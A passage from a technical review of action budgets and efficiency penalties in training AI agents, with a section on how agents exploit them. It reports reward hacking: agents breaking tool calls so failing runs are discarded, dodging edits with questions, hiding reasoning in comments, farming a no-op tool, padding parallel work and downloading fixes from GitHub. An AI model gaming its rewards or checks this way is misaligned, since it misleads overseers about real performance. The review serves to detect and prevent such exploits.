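Fang and Sun keep the division but calculate separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency. They limit the efficiency advantage to 0.99 times the size of the accuracy advantage, plus a small constant, and multiply the result by 0.9 before adding it to the accuracy advantage. If a correct run has an accuracy advantage of +1, even the worst efficiency score lowers it only to about +0.1. When every run is correct, the accuracy advantage is zero, so the limit is just the small constant. Wasteful runs can then still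 get a slightly negative advantage, which teaches the agent to prefer shorter ones.

In their test with a 1.5B maths model, training without this limit collapsed near step 1,100. The model answered 30.0% of one set of 30 problems correctly and 20.0% of another, making about 0.3 calls per problem. With the limit, training stayed stable, and the model answered 33.3% and 26.7% correctly, making 0.5 and 0.7 calls per problem. The accuracy differences are only one problem on the first set and two on the second, so training stability is the more informative result, though it comes from a single comparison.

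### How the designs compare

The accuracy figures below cannot be used to rank the designs, because each study used its own tasks and comparison model. Most of the agents made only one or two calls per question, so the main evidence here that an efficiency reward can reduce long strings of retries comes from CARE-PO's tests on GAIA, which allowed up to 20 calls.

| Design | What carries a price | Reference point for the price | Effect on accuracy |
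|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty tested by Tang and colleagues | Searches in all runs | None | Lower than with the outcome reward alone |
| Allowance by Abdelaziz and colleagues | Calls above the allowance, in all runs | Reference solution plus half as many calls | 0.1 to 4.0 points higher than without the penalty |
| SAAS by Tang and colleagues | Searches in correct runs | Success without search, or the fewest searches in a correct run | Slight, temporary drop when the penalty began |
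| OTC by Wang and colleagues | Calls in correct runs | With GRPO, the fewest calls in a correct run so far | −4.8 to +5.3 points on NQ and HotpotQA, against Search-R1 |
| CARE-PO by Ye and colleagues | Calls, exact repeats and missing evidence | Budget fixed before training | −0.4 to +6.1 points on GAIA, against the released models; losses on shorter questions at 9B |
| *Learning When Not to Act* by Chen and colleagues | Extra calls, at a lower price on hard tasks | Fewest calls in a correct run of the group | 2.4 points higher on maths and 2.9 on HotpotQA than without the price |
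| AdaTIR by Fang and Sun | Calls in correct runs on easier tasks | Limit on calls | −2.4 to +3.3 points, against GRPO |
| Composer 2 by Cursor | Tokens, calls and turns | None; the price falls as effort grows | No comparison published |

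## Budgets the agent can see and plan by

An agent cannot adapt its plan to a limit it does not know about. Suppose it must choose between a quick search, which takes 1 call and finds the right answer 30% of the time, and a thorough one, which takes 8 calls and finds it 80% of the time. The harness stops half of all runs after 5 calls and the other half after 10, and a run stopped early earns nothing. If the agent does not know which limit applies, its best choice is the thorough search, which succeeds 40% of the time and uses 6.5 calls on average. If it knows the limit, it can use the quick search when the limit is 5 and the thorough one when the limit is 10, which raises its success rate to 55% and lowers its average use to 4.5 calls.

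An agent trained under one hidden limit can still learn to finish in time, because runs that finish score higher, but what it learns fits only that limit. Developers can instead show the agent how much of its budget it has used, state the limit in the prompt, or train it on many stated limits so that it learns to adapt to each.

### Counters and late warnings

Showing agents how many actions they have used may be enough to keep them from running out before they submit anything. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 120 shell commands to write a new file. In one of their two harnesses, they added the number of commands used so far to every command's output. Without this count, agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing, which failed every test. Ma and colleagues give no figures for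 how often this happened with or without the count.

A warning near the end is simpler still. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents have to rebuild a program from its executable and documentation within 1,000 steps and six hours. When fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain, the harness prompts the agent to wrap up and make sure its code compiles. This can save work that is nearly finished, but it comes too late for the agent to change its plan. Few agents probably came close enough to the step limit to trigger the warning, because the nine models averaged between 15 and 475 model calls per task. Yang and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the warning.

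### A running account of what is left

In a 2025 study from Google and two universities, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a more detailed counter. Their agents could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit on calls to each tool. After every tool result, the counter, called Budget Tracker, showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. The agents received no extra training.

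The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Version | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

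Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches even when it could have made 100. Liu and colleagues explain that it stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck, and it had no information about its remaining budget. They emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. When both agents had a limit of 10, however, the one with the tracker made more calls and cost 31% more.

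The additional calls were relatively good value. The tracker raised the cost per question by 1.6 cents and accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which works out to about 64 cents for each additional correct answer. Raising the plain agent's limit from 10 to 100 cost about $2 for each additional correct answer.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, although some of these gains are within the variation between runs. The tracker also included initial guidelines for different budget levels and repeated instructions to make the best use of resources, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of showing the agent its budget.

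The researchers then built a larger system, BATS, around the counter. The agent keeps a checklist that includes failed steps, so it does not repeat them. It checks each answer it proposes against every condition in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues, or abandons that line of search, depending on the result and the remaining budget. BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent under the same limits. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it scored 18.7%, so about half of the improvement came from using the remaining calls for new attempts.

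### Training on many stated limits

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained search agents to work under whatever limit the prompt states. Their method, AnySearch, has two phases:

1. For the first 100 training steps, the prompt states the total number of searches, and a counter shows the number used and remaining before every turn. The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. The limit falls from 5 searches to 1, with 20 training steps at each level.
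2. For the other 400 steps, the counter and the advice disappear. The prompt states only the total, and the agent has to keep count itself. The trainer draws the limit at random and favours limits at which the agent has been least accurate. A limit of 1 came up 28–30% of the time once the distribution settled, and a limit of 5 about 12%.

Most of the reward depends on a correct answer, which earns 0.5. Correct runs can also earn an efficiency reward for leaving searches unused. If B is the stated limit and s the number of searches in the run,

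efficiency reward = ((B − s) ÷ B) × (1 − (s − fewest) ÷ (most − fewest)),

where "fewest" and "most" refer to the searches in the group's correct runs. The first factor is the share of the budget saved, and the other places the run between the most and least economical correct ones. The trainer multiplies the result by a weight of 0.3 times the share of the group that answered correctly.

Suppose the limit is 5 and three of five runs are correct, so the weight is 0.18:

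| Searches in the correct run | Share of budget saved | Position among correct runs | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0 |

The effect of one more search on the share saved depends on the limit in the prompt. It lowers the share by 0.2 when the limit is 5 and by 1 when the limit is 1.

The efficiency reward has a smaller weight on harder questions to protect exploration, much as the earlier designs set lower penalties on harder tasks. If only one run in five is correct, the weight is 0.06, so even a large saving in searches adds little to the 0.5 reward for a correct answer. In a test with Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a constant weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 35.4%. Removing the efficiency reward lowered it to 34.8%, so in this case rewarding the agent for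 saving searches also made it more accurate.

Sun and colleagues checked whether that reward made the agent give up too early. They compared agents trained with and without it on about 12,600 questions. The agent trained with the reward correctly answered 417 questions that the other agent missed, and missed 77 that the other agent answered correctly. It still had unused searches on 41 of those 77.

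The next table shows the 7B model's accuracy at three limits. Training never included a limit of 6. The last column shows accuracy divided by the reported number of correct answers per search, as a range across the four benchmarks.

| Stated limit | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 35.1% | 19.2% | 38.4% | 1.20–1.27 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 36.4% | 20.5% | 39.8% | 1.17–1.22 |
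| 6 | 39.8% | 37.2% | 21.2% | 40.8% | 1.12–1.20 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the limit, but the average number of searches did not. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of an agent that searches in proportion to its budget. They give one example in which the agent made four searches under a limit of six, but such cases must be rare. Perhaps a higher limit led the agent to search more on hard questions and less on easy ones. Search counts for individual questions would show whether it did.

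Tighter limits are a better test, since an agent that averages 1.2 searches rarely reaches a limit of 4. On Bamboogle, with a limit of 3, AnySearch answered about 38% of questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 34%. With a limit of 8, AnySearch reached about 42%, while Search-R1 levelled off around 37%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a 4-point difference is five questions.

The training made the counter unnecessary, since putting the counter and advice back afterward barely changed accuracy. An agent that had both throughout training did noticeably worse when they were removed, especially under low limits. But counting five searches is easy, so the result may not carry over to a coding agent that takes hundreds of actions.

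### Effort tags

A prompt can also indicate how freely to use tools without giving a number. In CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues add a low-effort or high-effort tag to the prompt, with a sentence explaining it. Under the low-effort tag, the agent should prefer fewer calls and stop once it has enough evidence. Under the high-effort tag, it may make extra calls that are likely to increase confidence or recover missing evidence.

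During training, each tag also changes the reward. Near a task's reference budget, the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large under the low tag as under the high tag. If the reference budget is 4 calls, one more call lowers the efficiency factor by about 0.19 with the low tag and 0.08 with the high tag. The high tag also gives failed runs 2.25 times as much credit for the evidence they found. Each group mixes tags, so training compares runs with different tags on the same task.

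To separate the effect of the words from that of the prices, the researchers tested the 9B model on GAIA in three versions:

| Version | Low tag: correct | Low tag: calls | High tag: correct | High tag: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released, tags only | 37.0% | 7.01 | 40.6% | 7.77 |
| Trained with one price for both tags | 39.2% | 4.07 | 40.6% | 4.91 |
| Trained with different prices | 39.8% | 3.42 | 43.8% | 4.44 |

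Training reduced the number of calls far more than the tags did. The gap between the tags was 0.8 calls in the first two versions and 1.0 in the last, so the wording alone accounts for much of the gap. The different penalties had a larger effect on accuracy, increasing the high tag's advantage from 1.4 points to 4.0.

The extra calls did not help every model. In the GAIA results given earlier, the 27B model was less accurate with the high tag than with the low one, and the 4B model was no more accurate. On one question, the 27B model made 3 calls with the low tag and 7 with the high tag, using the 4 extra calls to recheck an answer that was already right.

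Ye and colleagues also tried telling the released 9B model its call budget without training it. Its calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50, and its accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. Liu and colleagues had better results without training, but they used larger models and updated the count after every call.

### A small experiment with sampled budgets

In a Stanford student project, *Budget-Conditioned Tool Use for Countdown Reasoning*, De Donno tested whether a very small model (0.5B parameters) could learn to obey a stated budget of tool calls and use more calls on harder problems. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and could try out combinations in Python. Each prompt allowed K calls, with K drawn at random from 0 to 3. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.8 for every call above K.

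The model stopped using Python at every value of K, so it had no calls to distribute between easy and hard puzzles. The size of the penalty probably explains this. A model that ignores K and always makes one call exceeds the budget a quarter of the time, which lowers its average reward by 0.2. In a separate test, the first call raised accuracy by only 12.5 points. Making no calls is therefore the best policy until the model learns to adjust its calls to K. Adjusting them would have been better, because calls within the budget carried no penalty, but the model did not learn to do this.

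Under two other rewards, the model kept using the tool but did not learn to follow K. When the harness enforced K as a hard cap during training, the model learned to make about 1.8 calls regardless of the K in the prompt. When the reward included a bonus for useful calls within the budget, the model made one call at every K.

Imitation did teach the model to follow the number. De Donno trained it on examples with exactly K calls, and many of these examples ended in a guess after K failures. The table compares this model with another that had learned to use Python freely and had a hard cap only at test time.

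| K | Imitation: calls | Imitation: correct | Hard cap: calls | Hard cap: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21.2% | 0 | 18.0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.8% | 1.0 | 30.5% |
| 2 | 1.89 | 18.6% | 1.8 | 35.6% |
| 3 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 2.5 | 37.6% |

The imitating model stayed within the budget but did not use it well. It was less accurate with one call than with none, and with budgets of 4 and 5, which were not in its training data, it still made only about 2.7 calls. The two models were trained differently, so the accuracy gap is not purely an effect of the cap. The test used only 50 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each.

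Agents can learn to make more calls on harder tasks without seeing a numeric budget. Late in CARE-PO's training, the 27B model's successful runs averaged 2.6 calls on tasks with a reference budget of 3, and 3.5 on tasks with a budget of 4 or 5. This pattern was absent early in training. None of these experiments tests whether agents save calls for later tasks, because unused calls never carried over. Testing that would require one budget for several tasks.

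### Budgets in commercial models

Developers who use Anthropic's Claude models can set both an effort level and a task budget. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, effort controls how thoroughly the model reasons about each step, while a task budget covers its total work in response to one user message. The budget must be at least 20,000 tokens and includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the answer. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left. Task budgets are still in beta, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are among the models that support them.

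Anthropic says the model will use the countdown to set priorities and finish in an orderly way, for example by summarising its findings. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. A separate hard limit caps the tokens generated in each request. Anthropic's documentation gives no measurements of how closely the model keeps to its budget or how the setting affects success.

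The countdown also doesn't match what the user is billed for. In Anthropic's example, a security review with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 over three requests. The countdown includes each tool result only once, so it leaves out the growing cost of rereading the context with each request. As a result, a late retry appears to cost the same as an early one.

A budget that is too small can stop useful work. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic warned that the model might refuse a task, sharply reduce its scope or stop with a partial result if the budget was clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. It also warned that the model would finish too early if the developer's software reported less budget than was left.

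### When a limit becomes a target

Showing an agent its limit can make it use more calls, because it no longer risks a sudden cut-off. Suppose its current answer has a 60% chance of being right, and one more check would raise this to 65%. If a hidden limit has a 10% chance of ending the run before the agent can answer, checking first gives a 58.5% chance of success, so the agent should answer now. If a counter shows 20 calls left, it should check. When calls below the limit carry no penalty, the agent should keep checking until it reaches the last call or further checks no longer help.

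The Budget Tracker's results fit this account, since the agent made more calls under the same limit once it could see what remained. But the tracker also included encouragement to use the available resources, which could have had the same effect. De Donno's imitation experiment shows more directly that training examples can lead an agent to treat a limit as a quota. The SWE-Master agent tended to finish just short of its turn limit, but this is weaker evidence because the study had no version without a turn counter.

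Other agents left much of their budget unused. AnySearch made about 1.2 searches per question whether the prompt allowed 4 or 6, with a reward that was higher when it left searches unused. Anthropic noted in *extended thinking*, a 2025 guide to an older setting for reasoning tokens, that Claude 4 models might not use their full allowance, especially above 32,000 tokens. A stated limit therefore seems most likely to become a target when calls below it don't reduce the reward and the instructions or training examples encourage the agent to use them.

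This affects how developers should choose a task budget. Anthropic calls the budget "a target to pace against" and recommends starting at the 99th percentile of past token use, a level that only one task in a hundred exceeds. If most tasks use 30,000 tokens and the 99th percentile is 200,000, a model that treated the budget as a quota would use several times as many tokens as before on an ordinary task. Developers could detect this by comparing token use on ordinary tasks with and without the budget.

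## How agents exploit budgets and penalties

A budget or penalty depends on something the trainer can measure, such as the number of tool calls, which only partly matches what the developer wants. An agent exploits this mismatch when it learns behaviour that improves its score without improving the result. Developers have documented several such exploits in training, but others are only predicted from the incentives.

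### Agents that stop calling tools

Ye and colleagues trained a 27B agent with OTC, the reward that favours correct runs with fewer calls, and the agent almost entirely stopped calling tools. After step 300 of 500, it averaged 0.01 calls per run. When they repeated the training for 1,000 steps, the agent again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4B and 9B versions kept calling tools.

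Problems appeared on some tests before the collapse, but not on all of them. The OTC result for the 27B model in the earlier GAIA table comes from a version saved before the collapse, which was slightly more accurate than the released model. On Bamboogle, the same version made only 0.42 calls per question and answered 45.6% correctly, compared with 72.0% for CARE-PO at low effort.

An agent can reach this state in two ways. One is that guessing can pay better than searching, as shown earlier.

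The other comes from how GRPO compares runs within a group. If all eight runs in a group make no calls, they all receive the same call penalty, and the group contains no evidence that a search would have helped. At an average of 0.01 calls per run, at most 8% of groups of eight contain any calls, so the agent has little chance to relearn to search.

CARE-PO penalizes missing evidence, which makes guessing less attractive. It also adds a stored successful run to every group, so the other runs have a success to be compared with.

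If the agent guesses without making any calls in all eight runs and fails each time, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. A stored run that found all the evidence in 10 calls, on a task with a budget of 4, earns about 0.55. Adding it to the group gives it an advantage of +2.83 and each failed guess −0.35, so training favours the stored run's actions over guessing. Once most of the agent's own runs succeed with fewer calls, the stored run scores below average, and the trainer sets its advantage to zero so that the model does not learn to avoid a successful run.

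With these countermeasures, at every model size, at most 2.3% of runs late in training made no calls. In the 1,000-step test, the 27B agent levelled off at about three calls per run. The comparison does not show which countermeasure mattered. Removing the penalty for missing evidence from the 9B agent raised its calls from 3.42 to 4.00, but OTC had not collapsed at that size either, so this test reveals little about collapse.

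A similar collapse can happen in written reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7B model on maths with a bonus for short correct answers. The original model answered 88.8% of the test problems correctly, using about 5,550 tokens per problem. With the same reward, one training run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens and another at 59.6% with 591 tokens.

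When the researchers also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, all three versions they tested collapsed, even one in which this term had a thirtieth of the bonus's weight. They conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers leads to collapse. Three collapses are limited evidence for this, because if every run had a 50% chance of collapse regardless of this term, all three would still collapse one time in eight. The researchers also assume that longer wrong answers earn less, but the formula printed for these three versions subtracts more from shorter ones.

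Their remedy limits the bonus to correct answers and reduces it when accuracy drops. It cut tokens by 62% on the test problems while keeping accuracy about the same. The same idea could apply to tool calls, by reducing the penalty for each call when accuracy drops.

Training can also collapse without a penalty. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes search agents whose training collapsed under GRPO with outcome rewards alone. A developer who sees rewards and tool calls fall together should therefore compare against a run without the penalty before concluding that the penalty is the cause.

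### Runs that leave the record

Cursor trains its coding model Composer partly on real sessions with users, turning their responses into rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

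The incentive is the one derived earlier for masked runs, but this exploit is easier because a single broken call is enough to get an example discarded, whereas a truncated run has to last until the cap. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. It has not published how often the exploit happened or how the team noticed it.

Counting badly formatted output as failure works only while some runs in a group are still valid. *CIGPO* (2026), a study of agents that read evidence over several turns, describes a training run in which such output became more common until, by step 200, every run received the same penalty of −2. Every advantage was then zero, and learning stopped. *CIGPO* fixes this by adding rewards for turns that gain information, because these rewards still differ between runs.

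Developers have good reason to discard some runs, because the agent is not always at fault. An audit for the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that the sandbox caused at least one failure in about 16% of early runs. If such failures hit runs independently, 75% of groups of eight would contain at least one affected run. After the developers repaired the sandbox, the rate of false feedback fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, recommends reporting a failed set-up as a set-up failure rather than as a reward of zero.

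An agent's own actions can crash its sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes an agent that searched every file on its machine for some text. The search read a special system file, which triggered a bug and crashed the operating system's kernel. The agent had not tried to do damage, but if the trainer discards all runs that end in a crash, crashing the machine becomes another way to avoid a bad score.

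In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) predicted an exploit of this kind and designed against it. They trained groups of agents on 147 sets of tasks, some of which ran the agents' programs inside a restricted area during grading. If grading had stopped whenever the restriction failed, an agent could have disabled the restriction and turned every grade into an error. They therefore recorded the failure alongside the grade and let grading continue.

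They also warn against scoring a run as zero when the agent didn't cause the crash. Training treats these false zeros as real results, and because they tend to follow particular behaviours, they bias what the agent learns. To check whether the agent caused a crash, a developer could replay the recorded actions in a fresh sandbox. If the same command crashes the sandbox again, the run should count as a failure. If the replay works, the trainer can drop the run or repeat it.

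### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost no reward for code it did not write.

Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better. Asking makes sense if the answer raises the chance to 70%, because the edit then has an expected reward of +0.4 and the agent should make it. Jackson and colleagues report that under their actual reward, the incentive never shifted back from asking to editing, because of a quirk they do not explain. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

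Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. It changed the reward to stop the decline but does not describe the change. One option would be to score the whole conversation, so that a question earns reward only if it leads to a better edit. A flat penalty for each question would be simpler, but it would also discourage the agent from asking when a request is ambiguous.

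### Reasoning in comments and terminal-only use

An agent can also lower its measured effort by doing the same work where the trainer does not count it. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in AutoThink, an earlier method for teaching a model when to skip its separate thinking section. AutoThink gives correct answers a larger reward if the model skipped that section, which it determines from the first token of the response. A model can therefore skip the section and reason at length in the answer instead.

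On a set of competition maths problems, "non-thinking" responses from the first stage of AutoThink averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9% fewer than the 11,976 for thinking responses. The non-thinking responses skipped the thinking section but still contained phrases typical of reasoning, such as "Wait".

The remedy limits the length of direct answers separately for each question. The limit is twice the average length of the final solutions that follow the thinking section in the model's thinking responses to the same question, so if those solutions average 600 tokens, a direct answer may use 1,200. A direct answer within the limit earns 2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A longer one gets −2 even if it is correct, and a correct thinking response earns 1. A single limit for all questions works less well, because a plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than the reasoning for an easy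 one. With per-question limits, fewer than 10% of direct answers on every test set contained hidden reasoning, and models used about half as many tokens as before training.

Composer 2 showed behaviour that looks similar, but the cause is unknown. During training, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. The company says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such habits, but does not describe the ones it used here.

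Cursor does not say that its effort penalty caused the model to move its reasoning into comments. The penalty counts tokens in tool calls as well as in thinking, so it includes comments written through an edit. Moving reasoning into comments would lower the penalty only if tool-call tokens had a smaller weight, and Cursor has not published the weights. The comments might also have served as notes for later turns. One could test the penalty's role by training the same model with different weights and checking whether the reasoning moves.

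Terminal-only use is just as hard to interpret. An agent can read, search and edit files from a terminal, so one that uses nothing else may still be doing useful work. In *Learning to Present* (2026), by contrast, an agent that made slide presentations settled on a useless review tool, which always reported success and changed nothing. Each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01, so the agent could keep collecting it by reviewing the same slides.

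The average reward rose from −0.93 early in training to about −0.1 after the collapse, so the reward curve alone looked like progress. The study attributes the collapse to the step bonus and the lack of a term keeping the model close to its starting version. It recommends penalizing the use of tools that only report status, or reducing the reward for them with each use.

### Merged and parallel calls

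An agent can make fewer calls by putting several requests into one. This may save a lot of computing or almost none, depending on what happens inside the call. Suppose an agent needs 12 searches, and each returns 1,000 tokens. The last column is the total number of search-result tokens the model reads, including rereading.

| How the agent searches | Calls by the model | Turns | Requests to the search service | Result tokens read |
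|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search per turn | 12 | 12 | 12 | 78,000 |
| All searches in parallel | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12,000 |
| One program that prints a 1,000-token summary | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1,000 |
| One program that repeats a failing search 50 times and prints a 1,000-token log | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |

The parallel searches and the summarising program save computation because the model rereads less text, but neither reduces the load on the search service. If the trainer counts only the model's calls, the last program has the same count as the one before it, even though it makes about four times as many requests. We predict that a penalty per call would encourage agents to hide retries in loops like this wherever they can run code that calls their tools.

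Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, measured how much merging can save. Their agents handled 323 tasks in simulated products, such as booking meetings or editing playlists. In one version they called each tool separately. In the other they could also write programs that called the same tools. Across 11 models, the average number of calls by the model fell from 60.4 to 15.9 per task, and the average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. The cost fell for every model, though by very different amounts:

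| Model | Separate calls: success | Separate calls: cost per task | With programs: success | With programs: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | $3.40 | 81.1% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | $1.79 | 77.2% | $0.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | $0.63 | 77.6% | $0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | $0.028 | 47.7% | $0.024 |

These savings are real, since they lower the cost of tokens, but the number of calls is a poor guide to their size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 60% fewer calls with programs on a subset of 265 tasks, yet its cost over the full set fell by only 14%. Zheng and colleagues caution that fewer model calls do not mean less work, because one program can contain many requests. The costs cover only tokens, so the saving might be smaller or disappear with a tool that charges per request.

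Models that made more calls in parallel also tended to use fewer tokens. Grok 4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro, which made about two calls per turn, averaged 1.18 million tokens per task, while models that made at least four calls per turn averaged 0.44 million. The models differ in other ways, so parallel calls may explain only part of this gap, but its direction is consistent with the arithmetic above. The gap also supports the view that Composer 2 made a real saving, at least in rereading, when it learned to make parallel calls under its effort penalty.

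An agent can inflate a reward given directly for parallel work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained as an orchestrator, which splits a task among helper agents that work at the same time. Because such a model tends to do everything itself, the developers added a reward for starting helpers. Kimi's announcement of the model says this can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many helpers without dividing the task in a meaningful way. The developers added another reward, for completed subtasks, to prevent this. The announcement gives no measurement of the exploit.

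*ThreadWeaver* (2025) trained a model to reason along several branches at once and rewarded it for finishing sooner. The researchers looked for the same problem, in the form of redundant branches, and found no clear evidence of it. They had capped the speed reward, given it a small weight and limited each run to 40,000 tokens, any of which may have helped prevent it.

One way to tell useful parallel work from padding is to measure the time it saves. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, divides the time the work would take in sequence by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once but did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of helpers. However, useless helpers can inflate this ratio because their work counts toward the time in sequence. If a task needs 10 minutes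 of work and an orchestrator adds nine helpers that each spend 10 minutes on nothing, the ratio is 10 although the user waits just as long. Comparing the actual time with that of a single agent on the same task avoids this problem.

### Free retries as exploration

Some developers suspect that agents learn to use free retries for exploration. *The Retry Budget Your Agent Learned to Plan Against*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes an agent whose harness allows three retries per call. At first the retries handle temporary faults. Over the following months, the agent increasingly sends calls with the wrong arguments, reads the error and corrects them. Its success rate stays the same, but its cost rises.

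Exempting failed calls from penalties could plausibly encourage an agent to guess. Suppose it can guess a tool's arguments with a 30% chance of success each time, or read the documentation first and then succeed for certain. Guessing takes 3.3 calls on average and reading takes 2. If every call carries the same penalty, the agent does better by reading first. If only successful calls are penalized, guessing incurs one penalty and reading incurs two, so the agent does better by guessing. With an outcome reward and no penalty for calls, the agent has no reason to prefer either.

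But the post provides no data showing that agents learn this, such as measurements of an agent before and after the developer added retries. Its explanation is also inconsistent. It says the model's weights do not change and the agent adapts within a session, but that adaptation would not carry over to the next session, so it cannot explain a rise over months unless the agent keeps a memory between sessions. A change in the tasks or an update to the model could produce the same rise.

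The post's main figure does not support the claim either. The post reports that 466 of 513 retries in a test of 200 tasks called tools that did not exist, but it does not make clear which study this comes from. Those retries were wasted, but an agent that invents tool names may simply be making mistakes. By contrast, correcting a tool call's arguments after an error message is informed trial and error, and is often the right thing to do.

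Exact repeats have a simpler explanation in at least one case. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a 2B model with GRPO to help simulated users who sometimes left out details. About 70% of its dialogues contained an exactly repeated tool call. The study attributes this to a context that did not record that the call had failed, combined with a model whose choices varied little. Such an agent is not exploring, and having the harness record the failure would address the cause of the repeats, which a penalty on retries would not.

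The closest training result comes from a chemistry agent that Dariani and colleagues trained on recall, but they rewarded it for calls rather than for the outcome.

To test properly whether agents plan around retries that carry no penalty, researchers could train copies of one model with different numbers of these retries and compare their first attempts. If agents do plan around them, copies with more such retries should make more mistakes on the first call and read the documentation less often. The allowance of unpenalized calls that Abdelaziz and colleagues use would suit this test because the trainer can vary it without changing the task. If the reference solution takes 4 calls, an agent that treats the allowance as room to explore should drift towards 6 calls when 6 are unpenalized and towards 8 when 8 are.

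### Checks for a budget's design

These cases suggest several checks that a developer can make before and during training.

- Score some useless agents before training a real one. Zarov and colleagues recommend that agents which do nothing or always give the same answer should score about zero. In one of their tasks, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest program, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. For an action budget, the useless agents should include one that guesses at once, one that only asks questions, one that breaks its first call and one that repeats a call until the cap. If any of them outscores an honest attempt at a solvable task, the reward needs to change.
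- Count every exit. The runs that ended in an answer, a question, a broken call, a crash or a cut-off should add up to the number of runs started. It helps to break these figures down by difficulty. Random faults should be about equally common on easy and hard tasks of similar length, so exits that cluster on tasks the agent usually fails suggest that it is avoiding a score.
- Price the resource and not its label. If the developer wants to save tokens, a token of reasoning should cost the same in a comment as in the thinking section. If the developer wants to reduce the load on a search service, the service should count the requests, including those made inside programs.
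- Track accuracy on a fixed set of tasks that require tools, next to the number of calls and the mix of tools. The average reward can rise during a collapse, as it did for the slide agent.
- Look again after each fix, because blocking one exploit can push the agent to another. Zarov and colleagues removed solutions that their agents could find in the version history of some coding tasks. In the next audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.
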